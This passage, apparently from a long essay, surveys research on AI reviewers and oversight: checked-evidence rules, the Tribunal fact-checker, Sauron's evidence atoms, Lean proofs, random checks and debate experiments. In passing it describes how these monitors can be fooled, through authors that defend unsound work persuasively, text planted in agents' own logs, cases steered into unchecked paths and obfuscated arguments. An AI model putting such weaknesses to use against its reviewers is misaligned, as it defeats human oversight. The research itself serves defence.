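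If adding the agent's prose raised wrongful approvals and did not reduce wrongful refusals, Anthropic's rule would be right for agents of this kind. To support OpenAI's rule, the prose would need to reduce wrongful refusals, without raising wrongful approvals, by leading the reviewer to facts it would otherwise have overlooked. Showing the reviewer tool outputs but no prose might beat both, since the reviewer could see where job abc123 came from without reading the agent's opinion of it. This version would still expose the reviewer to planted instructions, so the test set would have to include some.

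## Admitting only evidence that can be checked

Hiding the author's explanation from the reviewer also hides any useful directions in it, while showing it leaves the reviewer to guess how much to believe. A third admission rule is meant to avoid both problems. The author may write anything, but a statement counts towards the verdict only if it passes a check that doesn't depend on the author's honesty.

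Under this rule, the patch author's sentence about the one function that shortens file names is not itself evidence. It gives the reviewer a reason to open that function and look for other callers, and it saves the reviewer some searching if it is true. Whatever the reviewer finds counts in full as evidence, so the author gains nothing by writing a false sentence.

This rule keeps persuasive writing from influencing the review. The reviewer runs the same check and gets the same result whether a justification is polished or clumsy, so nobody has to estimate how often the model under review defends bad work convincingly. Each approval also leaves a list of findings that someone else can recheck. The worry is that the rule will exclude many true and relevant statements, because no check exists for them or the available one is too strict. The review may then end in *abstention*, where the reviewer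 gives no verdict because it admitted too little evidence.

### From a matched quotation to a verdict

Quotations are the easiest evidence to check, because a program only has to search the source for the quoted words. The idea goes back at least to 2024. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue about a text that the judge couldn't see. The debaters relied on quotations that a tool had matched against the text, so the judge could at least be sure that the words were there. Pavlíček and colleagues call that check the ancestor of the one in the Tribunal, a fact-checker they published in November 2026.

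A match shows only that a passage contains certain words. Someone still has to judge what those words establish, and in the Tribunal this is done by a model that has not been shown the argument. Pavlíček and colleagues tested it on 300 real-world claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Each claim came with a packet of passages, usually eight. Some held the evidence that human annotators had collected for the claim, and the rest came from other claims on similar topics. The models could not search for other evidence.

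One claim was that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP. The correct verdict is "refuted", and the packet held three passages that put the share at 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. In one version of the Tribunal, the review went like this:

1. Two proposers read the claim and the packet separately. One looks for the strongest case the evidence can make, and the other for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. Either may argue for or against the claim, but it must attach word-for-word quotations. Both proposers quoted the three figures as refuting the claim.
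2. Code looks for each quotation in the passage it cites, and drops any that doesn't appear there as one unbroken stretch of text. The three figures passed.
3. A third model call, the auditor, reads the claim, the packet and the surviving quotations. It doesn't learn who proposed a quotation or what the proposer thought it proved. It answers that the quotations show the claim to be true, show it to be false, or do neither. Here it answered "false".
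4. Code admits a finding only if the auditor's reading agrees with the proposer's and the inference obeys a list of fixed rules. One rule requires that any comparison of numbers concern a period that the claim itself mentions. The auditor had dated the figures to 2017–2020, and the claim gives no date, so the code rejected the finding.
5. Code derives the verdict from the admitted findings. If they all refute the claim, the verdict is "refuted", and if they all support it, "supported". Findings on both sides give "conflicting evidence". With no admitted findings, the Tribunal abstains, as it did on Kenya.

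A last model call writes an explanation, but it can't change the verdict.

All six versions of the Tribunal abstained on this claim, while three ordinary reviewers that each read the same packet once all refuted it. The rule about time periods is sensible for web pages, where a figure from another year may be irrelevant to the claim. In the Kenya case, the rule blocked three consistent figures, none of them close to 24%.

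There is stronger evidence for keeping the auditor partly blind in step 3. Pavlíček and colleagues cite research in which a model drifted towards an earlier score it had been shown, even when told to disregard that score. An auditor that knew a passage was supposed to refute the claim might be swayed in the same way. So the Tribunal withholds the proposer's argument from the auditor, much as Anthropic withholds the agent's prose, but still passes on the pointer to the evidence.

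### What the Tribunal gained and lost

The sample contained 105 supported claims, 105 refuted claims, 45 with conflicting evidence and 45 for which the right answer was "not enough information". In the table, 9B and 27B are models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, both small by current standards. A *certificate* is a verdict from the Tribunal and the findings it is based on.

| Procedure | Right, of 300 | Claims decided | Decided verdicts that were right | Tokens per claim |
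|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single 9B reviewer | 186 | 203 | 75% | 3,754 |
| Same reviewer asked five times, majority vote | 196 | 212 | 77% | 18,678 |
| 9B Tribunal alone | 164 | 166 | 78% | 17,244 |
| 9B reviewer, with certificates replacing its verdicts | 195 | not reported | not reported | about 21,000 |
| Single 27B reviewer | 156 | 146 | 81% | 3,824 |

On its own, the Tribunal did worse than the small reviewer. Its six versions, which used different models in the various roles, got between 153 and 164 claims right because they abstained on almost half the claims. An abstention counted as "not enough information", which is usually wrong in this sample. When the Tribunal decided, its certificates were right 77% to 81% of the time, so its strictness added very little accuracy. It also almost never certified "conflicting evidence", so in practice it could get at most about 255 claims right.

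The Tribunal was more useful as a source of corrections. If its certificates replace the small reviewer's verdicts, and the reviewer's verdict stands whenever the Tribunal abstains, the score rises from 186 to 195. From the published counts one can work out where those nine extra answers came from. The certificate differed from the reviewer's verdict on 34 claims. The certificate was right on 16 of them, the reviewer on seven, and neither on 11. (In two of the 34 the reviewer had returned no usable verdict.)

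Asking the same reviewer five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and taking a vote did as well as the Tribunal for about the same cost. Both gains are small compared with the noise, since reshuffling alone changed whether the answer was right on 8% of the claims. If accuracy were the only aim, the vote would be the simpler choice. The Tribunal also produces a list of findings, but nobody has yet measured how often those findings justify the verdict.

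A different result supports the rule more strongly. Switching the proposers' model changed whether the answer was right on only 8% to 10% of claims, about as many as reshuffling the passages did. Changing the size of the auditor affected about twice as many. In one version, one of the two proposers was a model that got only 99 claims right as a lone reviewer, and it did no visible harm. An author that supplies evidence under such a rule should therefore have little influence on the verdict beyond the evidence itself. The experiment shows that a weak author does little damage, but these proposers were trying to help, and a dishonest author might do more.

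The auditor gained the influence that the proposers lost. Requiring checked evidence does not settle how much of it is enough. One claim named two men and said they had received eight-month jail sentences for throwing bacon at a mosque, but the report of the sentences in the packet didn't name them. The 9B reviewer treated the missing names as a minor gap and returned "supported", while the 27B reviewer found the evidence insufficient. In the Tribunal, the 9B auditor also certified the claim, and the larger auditors left it undecided. The larger models followed their instructions more literally, since the prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim. But the annotators had accepted the report as enough, so the literal reading counted as an error.

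### When the evidence isn't there

A reviewer that admits only checked evidence should abstain when there is none. To test this, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the annotators' evidence from every packet and left only passages written for other claims. They then ran two single reviewers and two versions of the Tribunal on these packets.

| Procedure | Claims still decided, of 300 | Decided verdicts that matched the right answer |
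|---|---|---|
| Single 9B reviewer | 43 (14%) | 63% |
| Single 27B reviewer | 21 (7%) | 81% |
| Tribunal, 9B in every role | 38 (13%) | 74% |
| Tribunal, 9B proposers and 27B auditor | 25 (8%) | 76% |

The all-9B Tribunal decided almost as often as the single 9B reviewer (the difference is within the noise), even though code had matched every quotation behind those 38 certificates. The quotations were genuine but came from passages about something else, and the procedure cannot determine which claim a passage was written for.

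Most of these verdicts matched the right answer, perhaps because a borrowed passage did bear on the claim or because the model already knew the answer. The auditors also became much stricter, admitting about a tenth of the proposed findings without the real evidence, compared with roughly half when it was present. A larger auditor helped, but it was also more reluctant to decide when the real evidence was present. The models differed mainly in how readily they decided, whatever was in the packet.

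### Checking what an agent did

Quotations can support claims about documents. An agent that has spent an hour on a task leaves other traces, such as changed files, a log of its tool calls and a final message that may be inaccurate. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents Sauron, a reviewer built for this kind of work. Sauron grades the agent against a list of criteria, and every claim behind a verdict must include a pointer to where someone can check it.

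The unit of evidence is an *evidence atom*, which consists of a claim, a type and a source locator. The type might be "value in the final state" or "event in the log", and the locator gives the exact place, such as a file path, a spreadsheet cell or the number of a log entry. An investigator model proposes the atoms, and a separate verifier fetches the cited content. A program compares exact values, and a separate model call that sees only the claim and the cited content judges claims that need interpretation. The verifier returns rejected atoms with a reason so the investigator can correct them. A verdict stands only if verified atoms support it.

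In their running example, a user asks an assistant to track February spending and update a report on a house fund. The assistant replies only that it has updated the report. One criterion requires the saved total for Amazon purchases to match the account data. The investigator finds $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the data the assistant had retrieved. Both atoms pass, but the amounts differ, so the criterion is unmet. If the investigator also claimed that the agent had emailed the report, but cited a source the verifier couldn't retrieve, that claim would be excluded.

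Human graders labelled 2,586 criteria from 100 such tasks. Sanayei and colleagues scored reviewers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real failures caught with the share of flagged failures that are real. Sauron scored 0.96. The best competitor, which could inspect files but not the log, scored 0.92, and a reviewer that read only the agent's final response scored 0.65.

They then built 637 pairs of task recordings, each with one clean version and one containing a planted fault. Sauron flagged 97% of the faulty versions and 2% of the clean ones. The reviewer that read only the response flagged 51% of the faulty versions and 68% of the clean ones. With the full log, it flagged 84% and 13%. But on faults where the agent's account contradicted the actual state of the files or data, it still flagged the clean versions far more often than the faulty ones.

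Sanayei and colleagues switched off parts of Sauron, including the admission rule, on a smaller set of 860 criteria. Hiding the log lowered F1 by 0.15, while accepting the investigator's claims without verification lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. Access to the evidence therefore mattered much more than refusing unverified claims. The comparison probably understates the rule's value for reviewing another model's justifications, because the claims came from the reviewer's own investigator, which had no stake in the verdict. An author seeking approval would make more claims that fail verification.

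The 0.03 came entirely from checking interpretive claims, so it depended on a model's reading, which can be wrong. Sanayei and colleagues warn that text an agent plants in its own files or log could still mislead these checks, and they haven't tested Sauron against agents trained to exploit it.

Sauron never abstains and marks any criterion it can't resolve as unmet, so doubt always counts against the author. Sanayei and colleagues examined the 65 criteria on which Sauron and the human graders disagreed. In 34 of these cases, Sauron had marked the criterion unmet because of its literal wording or a single sub-clause.

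### Evidence that only a tool can issue

Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, describes a system that answers questions about tables and uses the proof assistant Lean, rather than a model's reading, for the final check. The system grades its evidence as verified, supported, plausible or speculative. A grade can go down but never up, and a conclusion can't have a higher grade than its weakest premise. Evidence can enter as "verified" only if a tool returned it and the system recorded the result. A figure the model recalls from memory can't enter as "verified", however confident the model says it is.

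Suppose someone asks which state in a table has the highest rate of HIV. The system turns the question into a formal goal, which requires an answer and a proof that it is right. The model calls a tool, which returns "alabama" as the relevant row's entry in the state column. This is only a fact about the table, so to reach a conclusion about Alabama, the proof also needs a bridging rule that states what the rows and columns mean. A curator prepared this rule for the table in advance. The model then writes a proof from the recorded values and the bridging rules, and Lean checks each step. The system publishes the answer if Lean accepts the proof, and abstains if the model can't produce an acceptable one.

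Formal proof is the extreme case of checkable evidence. With the invented figures for a proof in ordinary language, a reviewer's approval had a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. The ratio for Lean's acceptance isn't limited in this way, because a false statement can pass only if an assumption is false or the checker has a bug. Ren places no limit on how much the model hallucinates, and an outsider can recheck the proof without rerunning the model. Systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof use Lean in the same way for mathematics, where a statement is self-contained. Accepting a claim about the world also requires trust in the tools, the data and the bridging rules.

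Ren's system correctly answered all 120 unambiguous questions in a test where the formal goals were prepared in advance. The same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) with the same tools but no proof requirement got 114 right, and without tools it got 107. Ren also altered some tables to contradict common knowledge, such as by setting Italy's GDP to $50. On 40 questions about these tables, Sonnet with tools gave the table's answer 34 times and the real-world answer six times. With the proof requirement, it gave the table's answer every time. But the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also did so on all 40 with tools alone, so not every model makes the error that the proof requirement prevented.

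The perfect score depended on the prepared goals. When Sonnet had to write the formal goal itself, the system answered 101 of the 120 questions correctly. It gave no answer to eight, and in four cases it proved something other than what the question asked. The other seven involved ambiguous questions or errors in the benchmark. So in ordinary use, the proof requirement produced fewer correct answers than the tools alone had, but every answer marked "verified" could be traced to a tool's output.

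### How many random checks are enough

Sometimes the reviewer can't check everything. In the conference schedule from Zhang and colleagues, a single random check gave very weak evidence, but it had a guaranteed minimum chance of catching a false claim. The test of the patch had no such guarantee. If 10% of unsound patches have passed it in the past, that is only an average, and an author that knows the test may be able to write an unsound patch that always passes.

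Zhang and colleagues work out how such checks accumulate, allowing for mistakes by the reviewer. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the reviewer performs correctly, and *c* the lowest probability that the reviewer does perform it correctly. In the worst case, a false claim always passes a botched check. The probability that it passes is then at most

$$\bar{q} = 1 - c\,(1 - q)$$

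After *n* rounds with the same bounds, a false claim survives with probability at most $\bar{q}^{\,n}$. The reviewer rejects at the first failure and accepts once $\bar{q}^{\,n}$ falls below a limit it chose beforehand. The guarantee holds even if the author adapts each answer to the earlier rounds.

One of their examples is a multiplication of two large tables of numbers, the matrices A and B, where the author supplies the product C. Instead of recomputing the whole product, which is laborious, the reviewer can pick a random list *t* of zeros and ones, multiply B by *t*, multiply A by the result, and compare the outcome with C times *t*. If any entry of C is wrong, at least half of all possible lists reveal the error, so *q* is 1/2. If the reviewer carries out each check correctly about 99% of the time, $\bar{q}$ is about 0.505. A false product then has at most a 6.5% chance of passing four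 checks and a 3.3% chance of passing five, so the reviewer needs five checks to stay under a limit of 5%.

More checks would make wrongful approval even rarer, but a correct product has to pass all of them, and it may fail one because the author doesn't answer properly or the reviewer makes a mistake. Under the example's assumptions, a correct product passes five checks at least 91% of the time. With six, the guaranteed rate falls below 90%. Five is the only number of checks that guarantees at most 5% wrongful approvals and at most 10% wrongful refusals.

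The results are much worse for the schedule. Suppose it must meet 100 requirements, and the reviewer checks one at random per round and gets it right 90% of the time. If the schedule violates a single requirement, each round has a guaranteed chance of only 0.9% of detecting the conflict. The schedule must pass 332 checks to bring the chance of missing the conflict below 5%, whereas a reviewer that made no mistakes could be certain after checking all 100 requirements once. With that many rounds at 90% reliability, the guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule is close to zero.

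One wrong entry in C affects half of all possible checks, while one clash in the schedule affects only one requirement in 100. Sampling works well only when someone can design checks like those for C, where one error affects many of them, and nobody has designed such checks for most of the work that models submit. The figures for the reviewer's reliability are also assumptions. The theory is meant for a human reviewer, but Zhang and colleagues have not measured how accurately people carry out such checks.

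### Reviewers that gather their own evidence

A reviewer can also look for evidence that the author never mentioned. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which the reviewer runs its own checks and uses the results to decide. It may run the code, search the web, query a database or split the work among several models. Some systems follow a fixed sequence of checks, and others choose each check based on the last result.

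You et al. give two reasons for wanting such a reviewer. The decisive fact may be missing from the text, as when an agent reports that it saved a file and only checking the disk can confirm it. Or the reviewer may not know the fact, such as the current recommended dose of a drug. A further reason applies when the model under review has a stake in the verdict, because it then has an incentive not to suggest checks that could count against it, such as a search for other callers of a function it patched.

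The published scores are mixed. You et al. compared five of these reviewers with three that only reason about the text, on three benchmarks where the task is to pick the better of two finished answers. TIR-Judge, which can run code while it reasons, scored 83.7% on RM-Bench, against 73.9% for the best text-only reviewer, but 66.7% on JudgeBench, against 67.7%. The other four scored below all three text-only reviewers on both benchmarks.

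These numbers are only a weak reason not to gather evidence, because the reviewers ran on different models and a careful reader could choose between the two answers to many of the questions from the text alone. Gathering evidence helps when the text lacks the deciding fact, as it did for Sauron and for OpenAI's code reviewer when it could open the repository and run code.

But more access gives the reviewer more ways to fail. It may investigate the wrong claim, misread a tool's output, or store a mistake in memory and carry it into later cases. Search results and files can also contain planted instructions.

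### The price, and the cases where little can be checked

The 9B Tribunal used more than four times as many tokens per claim as a single reading and took 111 seconds instead of 46. An earlier version that could search archived web pages for more evidence needed 12 or 13 model calls per claim, compared with fewer than four on the fixed packets. Grading the 2,586 criteria cost about $298 with Sauron and $76 with the reviewer that read only the final response. The extra time and money are easier to justify before merging a change to important software than for every shell command an agent wants to run.

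Abstention is the larger problem, because someone still has to decide what happens next. Sauron in effect refuses whenever a point is unresolved, which produces wrongful refusals. Sending the case to a person is safer, but the companies built automated reviewers partly because people approve nearly everything. In the Tribunal study, falling back on an ordinary reviewer recovered many correct verdicts, but it also meant that a model's unverified reading settled 134 of the 300 claims. An author that wanted to avoid the checks would only have to get its case into that group.

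Zhang and colleagues say their guarantees don't apply to creative work, contested judgments, questions about what people prefer, or claims about how a program behaves on *every* input, at least when the evidence consists of sampled checks. "This patch is safe" is such a claim. A reviewer can confirm that the tests pass and that the calling function shortens the names, but it still lacks a check that covers the whole claim unless somebody formally proves it. A reviewer that counts only what it can check may also grade the parts of the work that are easy to check and miss a mistake in the overall design.

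Zhang and colleagues also report earlier simulations by Sedoc and colleagues (2026), which suggest what happens when a reviewer makes decisions without being able to check much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered hard multiple-choice questions and defended its answers, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it and then accepted or rejected them. No prescribed checks took place, so this wasn't a test of the rule. On graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of the correct answers and 15% of the wrong ones without Sonnet changing them. On the much harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no sign that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check the difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood.

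A more capable pair of models did better on the same exam. With GPT-5.5 defending and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing, the reviewer accepted 73% of the correct answers and 37% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2. This evidence came from questions and answers alone, so a rule that admits only checked evidence would have excluded it.

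## Admitting argument and giving it an opponent

The fourth admission rule lets the patch's author argue freely but gives it an opponent, another model that gains when the patch fails. The rule relies on the opponent having an incentive to look for problems that the author has no reason to mention, such as a second function that calls the new code and passes names of any length.

Researchers call this kind of review a *debate*. They usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone who questions a single model and then decides whether to accept its answer is taking part in a consultancy, so the practice is more common than its name suggests. A *critic* is a model that assesses or attacks the author's work to help the reviewer.

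### Why a lie should be harder to defend than to expose

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set debate up as a zero-sum game between two models. Both models see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human then picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving et al. say that only experiments can show whether that is true in a given setting.

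"AI safety via debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of the arguments for each place. But if both sides always pick their strongest reply, this one line of argument is evidence about all the others. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play a game.

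An opponent can save the judge a lot of work, as in a dispute about arithmetic. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a trillion, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which half is wrong. She then splits that half, and after about 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play, a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They call this an analogy, since real models don't play perfectly.

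In the patch example, a convincing defence was almost no evidence that a patch was sound, because the author could write one for 90% of its unsound patches. With a critic, the reviewer can learn from whether an attack succeeds. Suppose, using invented figures, that the critic finds an objection that holds up against 80% of unsound patches and 10% of sound ones. A patch that survives then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, which raises the reviewer's confidence from 80% to about 95%. If the critic rarely finds real faults, the ratio falls towards 1 and the debate adds little evidence.

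### Early results depended on what the judge could see

Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels, and two debaters chose which ones to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The judge lacked information that the debaters had, as did the judges in most of the later successes.

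The next experiments used people and long reading passages. In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported better results with longer debates between people, in which the debaters quoted from a text the judge couldn't read. Debate failed in that study when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. A year later, Khan and colleagues got debate to work with models as debaters, again hiding the text from the judge. Both human and AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy.

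Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, then tested nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Debate also beat a judge answering alone when the source text was hidden from the judge, though letting the judge read the text worked at least as well. On mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge and debaters saw the same material, debate had little or no advantage over the judge alone.

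Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, which is closer to an author justifying its own work. The judge was equally convinced whether the consultant chose the right or the wrong answer. When an opponent argued back, the judge accepted right answers slightly less often but was much better at rejecting wrong ones.

### When a critic helps a weaker reviewer

If nothing is hidden from the reviewer, the critic can help only by finding something the reviewer could have found but didn't. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this with 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where a solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. They determined whether an answer was right using hidden tests or an exact match.

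In each of five pairings, a stronger model wrote and defended an answer, and a weaker model reviewed it. The reviewer received the problem and the whole answer. Under debate, the stronger model also played the critic. It did not have to argue for a position it judged false in either role, so the critic could agree with the author.

Elasky and colleagues scored the reviewers by macro-F1, the average of a reviewer's F1 scores for recognising right answers and for recognising wrong ones. This penalises a reviewer that approves nearly everything. The largest Qwen model solved about 74% of the programming problems, so a reviewer that approved all its solutions would be right about 74% of the time. Its macro-F1 would be only 0.42, because its F1 for recognising wrong solutions would be zero.

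The table gives the gains in hundredths of macro-F1. It also shows, for a sample of the reviewer's correct verdicts, how often the reviewer worked through the problem itself rather than summarising what others had said.

| Author and critic | Reviewer | Task | Gain over consultancy | Reviewer checked, consultancy | Reviewer checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
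| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (within noise) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (within noise) | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the reviewer, the gain on the first pairing fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate. So debate produced gains of 7 to 16 points on three pairings and no measurable gain on the other two, where a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points could have gone undetected.

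In the three pairings that improved, wrongful approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and wrongful refusals hardly changed. A critic that names an input on which the program fails gives the reviewer a concrete reason to refuse. Opus 4.5 improved in a slightly different way. It had been refusing many correct answers that it couldn't have produced itself, and the critic mainly led it to accept more of them.

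Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a gain. One is that the critic must tell right answers from wrong ones better than the reviewer does from the answer alone. That was true of the three pairings that gained. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its reviewer, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. All the stronger models were better at checking answers than at producing them, so this more familiar gap did not predict which pairings would gain.

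The reviewer must also check the critic's claims itself. If the critic says that a program crashes on an empty list, the reviewer should trace what the program does with an empty list, rather than just note that the critic and the author disagree and side with one of them. The gpt-oss reviewer did its own checking in 82% of the sampled verdicts under consultancy, but in only 31% once a critic had spoken, and in 16% when it saw only the critic's opening statement.

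Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and both conditions failed on the same two, so the experiment doesn't show which condition matters. The gpt-oss reviewer's score also didn't fall when it stopped checking, presumably because the critic was about as accurate as the reviewer. Deferring to a careless or dishonest critic would lower the score.

Rebuttals added almost nothing to the debates. When Elasky and colleagues showed the reviewers only the answer and the critic's opening statement, the verdicts on the three successful pairings matched those from the full debates 94% to 99% of the time. The reviewers' final scores were also within three points of the critic's own score, so this kind of debate may make a reviewer about as good as its critic, but probably not much better.

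The same experiment directly measures the value of the author's defence. On the programming problems, the Qwen3.5-35B reviewer scored 0.661 when it saw only the answer and 0.692 when the author also defended it. With the answer and the critic's opening, but no defence, it scored 0.846, compared with 0.833 for the full debate, which included the defence. The defence therefore added about three points without a critic but gave no benefit when a critic was present. Adding a second consultant that defended its own answer, instead of a critic, made no clear difference with the larger Qwen pair and lowered the score by 5.6 points with the smaller one.

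A better reviewer would have provided much of the critic's benefit. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B reviewer with the 122B model, the reviewer's score under consultancy rose to 0.805, while its score under debate stayed at about 0.84. The gain from debate shrank from 14 points to 3.3, and with the simpler prompt it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The simpler prompt left out instructions to treat the author's defence as biased and to verify the answer independently. Without them, the smaller Qwen reviewer did about 8 points better under consultancy. In the debates where Elasky and colleagues looked for the cause, the reviewer had invented counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes, and used them to overrule an author and a critic who were both right. The gpt-oss reviewer did worse without the instructions, partly because it stopped formatting its verdicts properly.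 Telling a reviewer to be suspicious therefore does not reliably make it accurate.

### People gained from debate, and most AI judges did not

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report less favourable results for AI reviewers. They collected 507 judgments from people, who each saw one case, and more than 75,000 from models. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Each judge chose between two statements about a topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers assigned the debaters their sides, so one always defended a false statement.

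About half the human judges in each group began with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After a consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within random variation.

The percentages for debate correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers out of 92, so the final figure is not clearly better than guessing. The debate group also happened to start about ten points lower than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. However, confidence was some guide to correctness. In a larger pool of people who had read debates, 61% chose correctly, compared with 74% of those in the pool who were at least 75% confident.

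| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Gemma, a small model, mostly answered the questions correctly before reading the debates but did no better than chance afterward. Consultancy also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%. Carro and colleagues then gave AI judges a true or false belief in their instructions, which lowered the starting accuracy of the five commercial models to around 50%. Debate then raised it by 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7 for GPT-4o, and barely changed it for the other three. The three small open models lost 8 to 11 points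 on average, depending on how the researchers instilled the belief.

Debate helped three of the five AI reviewers in Elasky and colleagues' study, but few of those in Carro and colleagues' study. Carro's team suggests that debate works best when it supplies information the judge lacks. Their AI judges had little to gain because they had probably seen most of the facts in training, while the human judges had not. The team also thinks Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters, and the small open models too weak to evaluate the arguments.

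Two further differences probably matter, although neither study tested them. Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with the author, so its disagreement was evidence that the answer was wrong. In Carro and colleagues' debates, the researchers told each side to oppose the other, so the judge could learn nothing from the disagreement and had to rely on what the two sides said. The tasks also differed in how much a reviewer could check. A reviewer can trace a program on the input a critic names, or apply a proposed rule to the example grids. A judge reading two confident accounts of 1970s aviation policy, with no sources to consult, can only decide which one sounds right.

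One could test the first of these explanations cheaply by repeating Carro and colleagues' experiment with an opponent that is free to agree.

### Letting the reviewer ask the questions

A reviewer can also act as the opponent. In Sedoc, Zhang and Foster's *Trust but Verify* (2026), one model gives an answer and splits its case into three to five claims that the reviewer can assess separately. The reviewer then accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the claim it finds most doubtful. The first model replies to the challenge, and the exchange can continue for up to 12 turns. Sedoc and colleagues count an answer as reliable only if the reviewer accepts it and the first model never changed it. They treat a change of answer as a sign that the model had been unsure.

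One test of prover-verifier deliberation used the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the answers, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed them. The reviewer accepted 77% of the answers, and 84% of those were right, compared with 52% of the rest. When the reviewer had to make at least one challenge before accepting an answer, it accepted 65%, and 90% of those were right.

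Sampling Sonnet's answer eight times gave a slightly better signal. All eight samples agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right, though this took eight model calls per question instead of about three. The two methods caught different mistakes. The questioning had screened out eight of the 12 wrong answers on which all eight samples agreed.

Sedoc and colleagues warn about a reviewer that asks questions but accepts any confident reply. In their example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reviewed answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The answers it passed were 97% right, but so were 91% of those it didn't pass. The warning is sensible, but the example doesn't fit it well. A reviewer that accepted any confident reply would have passed nearly everything, whereas the published percentages imply that Flash-Lite passed 110 of 187 right answers and 3 of 11 wrong ones. Its main fault was failing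 to pass 77 right answers. The difference between 97% and 91% looks small mostly because Pro was seldom wrong.

GPT-5.5-pro questioned the same author for about 14 rounds on average, compared with two for Flash-Lite, and could start again after a failed attempt. It passed about 78% of the right answers, compared with 59% for Flash-Lite, and about the same share of wrong answers as Flash-Lite did. In this comparison, persistent questioning mainly reduced rejections of right answers.

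The method is limited by what the reviewer knows, so Haiku's approval was no guide to correctness on Humanity's Last Exam. Even the more capable pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had uneven results on that exam. In mathematics, 77% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 28% of the others. In engineering, 31% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 56% of the others, though there were only 25 questions. The method also assumes that the author honestly defends its best answer. Sedoc and colleagues say it offers no protection against an author that plans its replies to get past the reviewer.

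### Arguments too long to check

Irving and colleagues expected the honest side to find the flaw in a false argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this should work for a large code change. The critic says a function returns the wrong value. The code's author traces the function to show that it doesn't, and the critic disputes one step, a call to a library. The author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the live system runs a different version, so the reviewer now has to check only a version number.

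But a dishonest author can also break an easy question into many hard ones. Both sides may know that the argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it. If the rules require the critic to point to the mistake, the author wins. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which people ran into in 2020 when they debated physics questions in experiments at OpenAI.

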